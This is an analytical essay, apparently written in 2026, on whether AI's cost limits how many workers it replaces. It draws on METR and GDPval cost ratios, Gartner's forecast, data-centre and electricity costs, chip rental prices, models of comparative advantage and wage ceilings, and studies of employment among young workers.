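A critic of Ord reanalyzed METR's data on individual tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic took completed tasks close to the model's time horizon and divided the cost of the AI by the cost of a person doing the same task. For recent leading models the ratio was about 3%, and it hadn't risen as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The critic also tested what would happen if employers refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. The time horizon doubled about every three months whether spending was unlimited or capped at a thirty-second of the human cost. The cap ruled out some models, but enough others could work within it to sustain the trend.

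The two analyses differ mainly in which costs they divide by which hours. Suppose an agent completes a one-hour task for $1 and a four-hour task for $10, and these results give it a time horizon of 1.6 hours. Reaching that horizon requires a budget of $10 per task, because the four-hour success counts towards it. Ord's method divides the $10 by 1.6 hours and gets $6.25 an hour, although the agent cost at most $2.50 per hour of human work on either task. In METR's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while reaching a horizon in that range under Ord's method took a budget of more than $10.

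The reply is more convincing about the trend because it covers more and newer models and uses actual task costs instead of a maximum budget. It also weakens Flight's argument, because among the tasks that models completed, longer ones cost no more relative to human labor.

However, as the critic acknowledged, a model may complete only the long tasks that happen to be cheap for it. An employer also pays for failures. A 50% success rate means one failed attempt for every success, so the 3% becomes 6% if failures cost the same as successes, and 18% if they cost five times as much. The critic found no upward trend after including failed attempts, but the ratios did rise for some models with costly failures, including o3.

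Ord's figures are still a useful warning about pushing a model to its limit. An employer who keeps paying for more computing on a task that is slightly too hard may spend more than an engineer would cost. The employer could avoid most of that waste by setting a spending limit and handing the task to a person when the agent reaches it. Neither analysis includes the cost of checking the agent's work.

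### Gartner's forecast

AI is less likely to save money in customer service, because the workers it would replace are often paid little. In January 2026 the consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolved, more than many offshore human agents cost. Patrick Quinlan, a Gartner analyst, said that full automation would be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations". His colleague Emily Potosky told CX Dive that companies used to replace workers with cheaper technology, but are now considering technology that costs more than the workers.

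Gartner gives three reasons. Data centres are becoming more expensive, AI suppliers will stop subsidising growth and start seeking profits, and companies will use AI for more complex problems, which take more tokens and require expensive specialists to set up.

The forecast supports Hanke's claim for a large and visible group of jobs, but Gartner's announcement doesn't include a breakdown of the $3. Tokens alone are unlikely to account for it. If the prices of the cheapest models kept halving every 1.1 years, the rate Du found, $3 in 2030 would buy as many tokens as about $37 does now. At Muse Ember's average price of 7 cents per million, $37 buys more than 500 million tokens, far more than it takes to sort out a late delivery. To reach $3, companies would have to use much more expensive models or spend most of the money on specialists and software. Specialists who set up a system are largely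 a fixed cost, which a big call centre can spread over millions of calls.

If AI moves from resetting passwords to settling insurance disputes, its average cost will rise, but a person also takes longer to settle a dispute than to reset a password. A fair comparison would use the human cost of the same problems. Offshore agents are the cheapest human alternative, so a company whose agents work in a high-wage country could still save money by paying $3 for AI.

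Gartner's claim that the margin for error is small is better supported. If a person resolves a problem for $3 and AI succeeds two-thirds of the time, AI saves money only if each attempt costs less than $2, including any checking. Companies also tend to move to newer models, which have often cost more per task. Gartner also expects regulations guaranteeing access to a human to increase the work of human agents by 30% by 2028, which would preserve those jobs regardless of what AI costs.

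### Are today's prices subsidised?

Gartner assumes that suppliers sell AI below cost, but gives no figures. Suppliers' losses are weak evidence for this, because a supplier can make money on every answer and still lose money overall.

Suppose a supplier receives $10 billion a year from customers and spends $6 billion on the chips and power that serve them. That leaves $4 billion, a 40% margin on inference. If it also spends $9 billion training its next models, it reports a loss of $5 billion. Investors are subsidising future models, while customers pay more than the marginal cost of the current ones. If investors left, the supplier could stop training and make a profit without raising its prices.

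If the same supplier spent $12 billion serving those customers, it would lose money on inference. Cutting training wouldn't make it profitable, so it would have to raise prices or find a cheaper way to run its models. Revenue minus the cost of serving customers distinguishes the two cases, but this figure can be misleading. A supplier with hundreds of millions of free users may include the cost of answering them, which lowers the margin even if paying customers more than cover the cost of their own use.

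Prices for open-weight models help show whether AI work is really getting cheaper, without relying on any developer's accounts. A company that hosts somebody else's model has no training costs to recover and little reason to keep selling computing time at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues left out prices of zero, which they took to be promotions. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell almost as fast for open-weight models as for all models, 4.6-fold a year compared with 5.3-fold, so most of that fall was probably real progress. In mathematics the difference was much larger, 4.7-fold compared with 11.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute such gaps to competition squeezing profit margins, but some suppliers may also have been selling below cost.

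The check works less well for the strongest models. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and mid-range prices, but closed models still scored highest, so there was no equivalent open model whose price could be used to estimate their running costs. The 2026 price rises aren't clear evidence of higher running costs either. OpenAI may have charged more for Astra because the model was more expensive to run, because customers would pay more, or because the company wanted to reduce a loss.

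If efficiency keeps improving, the end of even a large subsidy would delay the replacement of workers more than prevent it. Suppose employers pay half of what their AI costs to run, and suppliers then double the price. If the cost of a given ability falls fivefold a year, the price returns to its old level in about five months. If the cost falls threefold a year, that takes about eight months. If employers start out paying only a tenth of the cost, the delay is between about one and a half years and just over two. Shortages of chips or electricity could lengthen the delay by pushing costs up.

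## Do chips, electricity and water limit how many workers AI can replace?

Hanke expects the cost of scarce resources to determine how many workers AI replaces. Scarcity could limit that number by making AI more expensive than a person for the same work, or by delaying the data centres AI needs. High prices and delays often occur together, but a town can stop a data centre by refusing a building permit, without making electricity any more expensive.

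### What the biggest spenders plan

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at between $720 billion and $740 billion, based on the companies' October guidance. The $700 billion in IT Home's report for 凤凰网 is therefore now slightly too low. The four companies spent more than $210 billion of the total from July to September, 84% more than in the same months of 2025.

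The $1 trillion that IT Home gave for 2027 is less firm. IT Home called it a plan, but in October the companies gave no figures for 2027, only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely. Other forecasts are higher because they cover more companies. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from five American companies, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026; roughly, "AI giants' spending set to pass $1.2 trillion in 2027"). The research firm TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion from nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

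Only part of this money goes on AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of spending in the third quarter, and Amazon also builds warehouses. The totals also don't show what a unit of AI work costs. A single data centre is a better guide to that.

### What a data centre costs to run

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimated that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. The building costs $2.2 billion, substations and other links to the grid cost $0.4 billion, and chips, servers and networking equipment cost $5.6 billion. The equipment figure assumes that AI chips use about 70% of the campus's capacity.

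The $8.2 billion comes to $1.64 billion a year when spread evenly over five years. At full load all year, the campus would use about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $123 million at 7 cents each. That brings the yearly total to $1.76 billion, of which electricity is about 7% and computing equipment is nearly two-thirds.

Different assumptions change electricity's share, but it stays well below half:

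| Assumption | Capital cost per year | Electricity per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $1.64 billion | $123 million | 7% |
| Electricity costs 14 cents | $1.64 billion | $245 million | 13% |
| Cooling adds 30% to power use | $1.64 billion | $159 million | 9% |
| Investors require an 8% return | $2.05 billion | $123 million | 6% |
| Equipment lasts 3 years, the rest 20 | $2.00 billion | $123 million | 6% |
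| Equipment lasts 6 years, the rest 20 | $1.06 billion | $123 million | 10% |
| The same, and electricity costs 14 cents | $1.06 billion | $245 million | 19% |

Google gives six years as the useful life of its servers and networking equipment. A cheaper campus would also raise electricity's share of the yearly cost. Epoch AI put the capital cost of a 1.1-gigawatt data centre at $35 billion, or $32 million per megawatt, compared with Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 million. At Epoch AI's price, electricity would make up about 9% of the yearly cost.

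The estimate leaves out repairs, taxes and staff. Staff would add little to it, since a finished data centre typically employs only 50 to 150 people (Krugman 2026, *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*).

Water, the first resource on Hanke's list, costs the campus even less than electricity. Suppose the campus evaporates two litres of water for every kilowatt-hour it uses and pays $2 per cubic metre. It would need 3.5 million cubic metres a year, which would cost $7 million, or 0.4% of its costs. These assumptions are illustrative, but water would have to cost $35 per cubic metre before the campus spent as much on it as on electricity.

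Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of computing by about 7%. If OpenAI had passed on the full increase, the average GPT-5 attempt on GDPval would have cost 81 cents instead of 76. If a scarce resource makes AI too expensive, it will probably be chips.

### Cheap resources can still be hard to get

The same campus could still cause a water shortage. The 3.5 million cubic metres it uses would supply a town of 32,000 people for a year, at 300 litres each a day. In a dry district, the council might refuse to supply that water at any price. The developer could then choose a cooling system that recirculates its liquid and evaporates less water, or build somewhere wetter.

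Electricity is harder to do without. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes and draws it almost continuously. Getting grid capacity, transmission lines and permits can take several years, and he considers this the main constraint in many places. Developers can afford to pay much more for electricity, but that won't get a transmission line built within months.

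Developers can often avoid a local shortage by building elsewhere. Models don't need to be trained near users, and Van Nieuwerburgh finds that new projects are spreading to regions with spare power. He expects inference to stay closer to cities, because people want quick replies. But quick replies matter less for the jobs AI could take over from employees. If an agent spends an hour reconciling accounts, nobody will notice a delay of a tenth of a second.

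Local opposition also stalled or blocked at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the investment blogger shirlawncap reports in *The Big Data Center Debate*. That is nearly a fifth of what the four companies expect to spend this year, but the lasting loss is probably smaller because stalled projects may restart or move. The same post cites a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 will be late. In October, Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

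### How fast supply is growing

Despite these delays, the supply of computing power is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

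In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw processing power had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that the higher figure comes from an index that also measures memory and communication between chips. An agent's long history takes up a lot of memory, so a chip can spend much of its time waiting for data. When that happens, faster memory helps more than faster arithmetic.

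Some of this growth in computing power comes from better chips and some from higher spending. Epoch AI found that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, spending has to grow by about two-thirds a year.

Companies could run short of capital for that spending before they run short of electricity. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion left after paying for their operations and investments, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta spent more than they took in during the latest quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will have to provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion the big cloud companies need between 2025 and 2028.

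Even if spending on chips stopped growing, each year's purchases would still add about 49% more computing power than the previous year's, as long as chips kept improving at the same rate. If the boom collapsed, as Hanke has warned, the chips already in place would keep working. A bankrupt owner's creditors might sell a data centre for half what it cost, and the buyer could profitably rent out the chips for less. A crash could therefore make AI cheaper for employers for a few years, even as it slowed the growth of supply.

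### How many workers' output could today's chips supply?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model roughly as capable as GPT-5. Output tokens are the text a model writes, as opposed to the text it reads. The range is wide mainly because a model is much slower when it has to read 128,000 tokens before writing 1,000 than when it has to read 8,000.

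Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI processing power, so the estimate below multiplies their output by 2.5 to include the other chips. It then multiplies the result by 3.4, Epoch AI's figure for yearly growth in capacity at a fixed model size, to project capacity at the end of 2026.

The number of tokens needed to do a person's job is much less certain. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's employees used an average of about 1 million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly let some software engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The low and high cases use the ends of this range:

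| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell output at the end of 2025, tokens per second | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 20 billion |
| Multiplier for other chips | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Multiplier for growth in 2026 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Share of capacity available for replacing workers | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Output tokens per worker per working day | 25 million | 5 million | 1 million |
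| **Full-time workers' output** | **2 million** | **150 million** | **10 billion** |

In the middle case, all the chips produce 25.5 billion tokens a second, and a quarter of those, or 6.4 billion, are available for replacing workers. If the chips run day and night, that comes to about 3.9 quadrillion tokens a week. Doing one worker's five-day week takes 25 million tokens, so the chips could supply the output of about 154 million workers, nearly the number of people with jobs in the United States. In the high case, they could supply the output of more workers than there are people in the world.

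The shares of capacity are guesses. The token figures come from people who use AI to help with their work, and doing all of that work might take far more tokens. But programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, and other office work may need fewer. GPT-5 did nearly seven hours' worth of GDPval work for 76 cents. At the rate Epoch AI used for Kimi, which includes the cost of the text the model has to read, that buys only about 63,000 output tokens.

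All three cases assume that a model like Kimi K2.6 could do the work, but for most jobs it can't. A stronger model would usually need more computing for each token. Epoch AI's guesses about profit margins imply that GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much per token to run as Kimi K2.6, which would reduce the middle estimate to about 40 million workers. The estimate also covers only work that consists of producing text or operating a computer, so it excludes physical work such as plumbing.

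A shortage of chips could prevent mass replacement today if agents need long histories and many tokens, but not if they can work with short histories and few tokens. The shortage would be less likely to prevent it for long. If capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, even the low case would reach about 275 million workers by the end of 2030.

Employers would also have to compete with everyone else who wants the chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, though it warns that its measures of demand are imperfect. It therefore expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to switch to smaller ones, which it expects will soon match today's best models.

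### Have compute prices risen?

Flight predicted that automation would push up the price of compute, and prices rose sharply in the spring of 2026. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 40%. The investor Tunguz found that the rental price of the newer B200 had risen from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later.

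The H100's price increase is especially informative because the chip does about the same work as it did a year ago, and its price would normally fall as better chips arrive. A newer chip may cost more per hour because it does more work. Tunguz's figures also imply that the price of the H200, the generation before the B200, rose from about $2.03 to $3.15 in the same six weeks.

Some of the increase soon reversed. The H100 reached $2.94 an hour on 25 May on one index and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). Prices for the newest chips were still high in the autumn. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives these median prices per chip-hour:

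| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The newest group's median may have risen partly because more powerful chips were added to it. The listings also change from month to month, so the middle group's small rise is better evidence of scarcity than the newest group's large one.

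The costs of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus give a rough idea of how much of the rental price is due to scarcity. If the campus has 1,400 racks of 72 AI chips, or about 100,000 chips, its yearly costs come to about $2 per chip-hour. An 8% return for investors raises that to about $2.50. The B200 rented for about twice that in late April. Staff, repairs and idle time would account for some of the difference. But since the cost of running a data centre didn't double in six weeks, most of the spring increase was probably extra profit for owners of scarce chips, which new supply could erode.

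SemiAnalysis reported that demand for AI had also pushed up the prices of DRAM and NAND, the two common types of memory chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a shortage of the special high-speed memory that AI chips need was one of the two main limits on AI chip production in 2025. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects expensive components to keep raising the average price of a rack of AI servers in 2027. Part of the growth in capital expenditure therefore pays for higher prices instead of more computing power.

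The rental and memory figures don't measure electricity prices. The clearest signs of scarce power are the delays in connecting data centres to the grid. Those delays can still raise the price of computing, because chips can't run until they have power.

The price rise that Flight predicted has happened for chips and memory, but mass replacement of workers doesn't seem to be the reason. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to demand for Anthropic's models and coding tools, growing use of open models, and newly funded AI companies buying computing time. Tunguz links the price jumps to new model releases. Some of that demand may come from employers replacing staff, but rental prices can't show how much.

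Higher compute prices are more likely to send work back to people when the work takes a lot of computing. If compute prices doubled and suppliers passed on the increase, it would barely matter on GDPval, because GPT-5 had a roughly seventyfold margin. But in the Remote Labor Index, a Fable 5.2 run that used its full $150 would cost $300, more than the roughly $261 it saves on average, so the client would do better to hire the freelancer.

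## Would cheaper AI mean fewer jobs?

If AI gets cheaper, employers will give it more tasks. Whether they then employ fewer people depends on which tasks are left, how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper, and whether new kinds of work appear.

Suppose a firm of 100 architects sells 100 home-extension plans a week. Each plan takes one architect a 40-hour week at $50 an hour, so it costs $2,000. AI then takes over the drawing, which took 30 of those hours, and the architects keep the 10 hours of site visits and conversations with clients. Each architect can now finish four plans a week. If the firm still sold only 100 plans a week, it would need just 25 architects.

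But plans are now cheaper, so the firm will sell more of them. The table assumes that the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers. Each 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1.2% where demand is strong and about 0.5% where it is weak.

| Cost of AI's drawing, per plan | Price of a plan | Architects needed, strong demand | Architects needed, weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600 (firm doesn't use AI) | $2,000 | 100 | 100 |
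| $1,400 | $1,900 | 27 | 26 |
| $600 | $1,100 | 51 | 34 |
| $100 | $600 | 106 | 46 |

The architects do worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than they are. It takes over most of their work but barely lowers the price, so few new customers appear. Once AI does the drawing, further price cuts bring back some of the jobs, or all of them if demand is strong. So expensive AI does protect the architects, as Hanke would expect, but only while it costs more than they do.

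The table also assumes that AI can't do the remaining ten hours of work. If AI could do that work more cheaply than an architect, extra demand for plans would create no work for architects.

Dario Amodei described a more extreme version of this in May 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said that if AI does 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. Customers would then have to buy about ten times as much for everyone to keep their jobs.

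### Which tasks are left

Radiology is the best-known example of a job that AI was predicted to replace but hasn't. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better than they do within five or ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet there is a shortage of radiologists and some hospitals have had backlogs of over a month. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain the results and sign the reports.

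The shortage of radiologists shows that employers can automate part of an important task for years without running out of work for the people who do it. AI may not have raised the demand for radiologists, though, since an ageing population needs more scans and demand might have grown as much without AI.

In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, quoted in Chicago Booth Review, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that the tasks in most jobs "must be performed together". If a radiologist has to look at a scan anyway before advising a surgeon, having AI read it saves less time than it seems to. An employer can cut jobs more easily when a task can be cleanly separated from the rest, as with the ten clerks' invoices.

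Seniority isn't a reliable guide to who has such a job. Furman thinks AI could do 95% of his work as a junior staff member at the Council of Economic Advisers, which was mostly writing memos and analysing data. It couldn't do what he did as chairman, because he spent most of his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings. But he considers junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, safer than some senior economists at his old office, because the junior staff run meetings and build coalitions.

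### If AI were better at everything

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could still have plenty of well-paid work even if AI eventually did every task better than any person. His reason is comparative advantage, which means being the producer who gives up least to do a task. He gives the textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because every hour he spent typing would be an hour not spent making deals.

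Smith's 2026 repost of the essay includes an example in which a certain amount of compute can provide $1,000 worth of medical care in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor provides $200 worth. The same compute could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering.

Suppose the doctor's next-best job would produce $50 an hour. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor takes the other job, they produce $1,050 between them. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200. So the doctor should see the patient, even though the AI is five times as good at it.

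This requires compute to be scarce. If there were enough of it to do all the valuable engineering, the best use of the rest would be seeing patients. Smith emphasised in the repost that he had said well-paid jobs were possible, not certain, and that they depended on limits that apply to AI but not to people. Such limits include a shortage of compute and legal restrictions on data centres.

Hanke thinks his argument would hold even if compute were abundant. A society with more AI would be richer and spend more, which would raise the value of AI's best uses, so using compute for anything else would always mean giving something up. He also notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which suggests that compute is hard to expand for reasons other than energy.

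Smith is right that compute would still have a price. However, the doctor's pay depends on how high that price is. Since the AI provides five times as much care, a fifth of the compute would match what the doctor does in an hour:

| Price of the compute | Cost of matching the doctor with AI | Most the doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
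| $50 | $10 | $10 |

In the top row, AI would cost more than the human appointment is worth, so the doctor can charge the full $200. In the bottom row, the doctor can still find patients, but only by charging $10. Comparative advantage holds in every row, but the doctor's pay falls by 95% from the top row to the bottom. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes this objection in general terms, arguing that the principle implies some human labour stays valuable but doesn't tell us how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

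The price of compute could rise or fall. A richer society would bid it up, as Smith says, while new data centres and better chips would push it down. So far, the computing power that a dollar buys has been growing by about half each year, even though chip factories have become more expensive.

Smith himself raises the example of horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things. After motor vehicles arrived, horse owners found better uses for the land and time that horses needed. People and data centres both need energy and land, so AI's owners could bid up the price of things that people need to live. Smith expects governments to prevent that with limits or taxes. If he is right, people's living standards would depend on politics as well as comparative advantage.

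### A ceiling on pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, turns this limit on the doctor's fee into a general model of wages. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that developers achieve AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. In his model, nobody can earn more for long than the cost of the compute that would replace them:

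wage ≤ price of compute × compute needed to do the worker's job

If a unit of compute costs $3 and it takes ten units to do an hour of somebody's work, that person can earn up to $30 an hour before it becomes cheaper for the employer to buy the compute. People with several skills do best by specialising in the work that AI would need the most compute to do, because that saves the employer the most money.

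Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work. He suggests that supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and the courts. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. But the people doing it earn less than the ceiling, because if they earned more, it would be worth using compute instead.

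In the model, the economy can grow without wages rising. Suppose ten workers each do work worth ten units of compute an hour, and the economy's chips supply another 900 units. At $3 a unit, the economy produces $3,000 an hour, and the workers receive $300 of that, or 10%. If the chips then supply 9,900 units, output rises tenfold to $30,000. The workers all still have jobs and still receive $300, but that is now 1% of the income, and the rest goes to whoever owns the chips.

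Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. They would stay there if they were better off, so their total pay outside the zone must be at least as high. Some workers could still lose a great deal, because the argument applies only to workers' total pay.

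In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They argue that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas people today already benefit from partial automation and could lose by going further. They add that the zone without AI would need land and minerals, and AI's owners might drive up the prices of both. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages no longer holds in that case, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of these resources.

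By a rough calculation, the ceiling on pay for office work could be as low as about 11 cents an hour. GPT-5 attempted GDPval tasks for 76 cents each, and each task took a professional nearly seven hours. The calculation assumes that AI does such work reliably and nobody has to check it. Professionals earn far more today because AI often fails and people have to check its work. For a longer freelance project, the ceiling would be about $5 an hour if running an agent cost $150 for work that takes a person 29 hours.

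In Restrepo's model, the obstacle to automation also affects how suddenly workers lose income. If compute is scarce, employers automate the easiest tasks first and wages adjust gradually. If the obstacle is instead what AI can do, employers automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and a worker whose last remaining skill becomes replaceable takes a sudden pay cut. Wages also fall suddenly in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model, which Smith cites, when AI takes over the last human tasks.

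Hanke describes employers held back by the price of scarce resources, which fits the gradual case. But the tests of office work in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit the abrupt case, because an AI attempt usually cost little and the main problem was that it failed. The gradual case is more plausible for physical work and custom-built vision systems. Thompson and colleagues note that even if the cost of automating vision tasks halved every year, employing people to do them would remain worthwhile for decades.

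### What has happened to jobs so far

In the United States, most studies find no large loss of jobs that they can link to AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, uses a national household survey to compare unemployment across occupations. Between 2022 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed. If AI were already causing mass layoffs, unemployment should have risen more among the most exposed workers.

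Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached the same conclusion in July 2026 with a different measure of exposure. According to Lichtenberg, he compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs include few, and found that unemployment hadn't risen more among the first group. The overall rate was 4.2% in June, and he didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring the public about jobs, but the finding contradicts its chief executive's warnings and is consistent with the Stanford brief.

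Young workers are the main exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for other firms. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

Between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore calculate that young workers' employment, relative to its 2022 level, was 19% lower in the exposed groups than in the others. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with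 6% for the whole sample.

The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and base pay did not adjust in the same way. This helps reconcile the study with the unemployment figures, because the household survey assigns unemployed people an occupation based on their last job. A graduate who has never had a job therefore doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or accountant. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

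Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people use AI to help with their own work. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused this pattern. The gap remained after they excluded technology firms and allowed for interest rates and remote work. However, it shrank when they compared occupations with similar levels of education, and some differences between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT.

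The sample may also exaggerate the gap. It overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that national surveys show a smaller gap. SIEPR points out that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and that two other studies found hiring in exposed occupations falling from about then. In an earlier version of the Brynjolfsson study, the decline for young workers wasn't notable until 2024 when additional controls were included. AI was much more capable by 2024, so it is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

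Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had reduced the growth of American payrolls by about 16,000 jobs a month over a year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. That comes to about 190,000 jobs a year, before counting most of the hiring that AI investment causes. The loss is noticeable in the affected occupations but small in an economy with more than 150 million workers.

### Is cost the reason for the small losses?

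These results fit Hanke's prediction that most workers would keep their jobs, but they don't show that AI's cost is the reason. That would take evidence that employers would have replaced more people if AI had been cheaper. The studies compare occupations by what AI can do or by how people use it, without measuring what an employer would pay for AI to do the work.

The researchers mostly offer explanations other than cost. McCrory emphasises that AI's abilities are uneven, so Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the O*NET catalogue, and that people still have to direct it and catch its errors. Jed Kolko, a former senior official at the US Department of Commerce, said in EconoFact's economics podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) that the large effects may come only when businesses redesign how they operate, which can take years. Chicago Booth Review stresses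 that employers can't easily separate some tasks from the rest of a job.

SIEPR comes closest to Hanke when it suggests that AI can profitably speed up only a small share of tasks. It offers this as one reason why gains in experiments may not yet have reached national productivity figures, along with bottlenecks and the cost of reorganising a business. The Census Bureau estimates that only about 20% of American firms use AI. Only 5% of firms report any effect on employment, with as many reporting increases as decreases.

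Employment fell among workers in their early twenties, who usually earn less than experienced staff. This is evidence against cost as the main obstacle to replacing workers with AI. Under the break-even rule, an employer saves more by replacing expensive workers, so if the price of AI were holding employers back, experienced staff on high salaries should be among the first to go.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI affects young workers more because they rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well, while experienced workers have learned things on the job that nobody has written down. Employers may also find it easier not to hire a graduate than to dismiss a manager. Both explanations fit the age pattern better than the price of tokens does.

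Firms' spending on AI also suggests that cheaper AI need not mean fewer jobs. SIEPR cites a study in which firms that bought AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years, mainly because of growth at the firms that spent most per employee. Those firms may have been growing anyway. But if price were all that kept AI from replacing staff, the firms that spent most on it would be the most likely to shrink.

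A better test would be to offer firms the same AI at randomly chosen prices and compare their hiring. Researchers could also track jobs after a supplier cuts the price of a model without changing what it can do. The widening gap for young workers doesn't settle whether lower prices reduce jobs, because AI became both cheaper and more capable as the gap grew.

### When the cost of AI takes jobs

Hanke treats the high cost of AI as protection for workers, but a company that spends heavily on AI may cut its payroll to cover part of that cost.

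In an April 2026 memo, Meta said it was laying off about 8,000 people, partly to offset other investments. It also decided to leave 6,000 open positions unfilled, according to *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026). Meta didn't name the investments in the memo, but it had forecast capital expenditure of up to $135 billion for the year, almost double the previous year's.

A week later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff more explicitly that the company had "two major cost centers", compute infrastructure and people, and that spending more on one left less for the other, as Quartz (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* gives the same account. On this explanation, people lost their jobs because Meta wanted to buy more chips, not because AI could do their work more cheaply.

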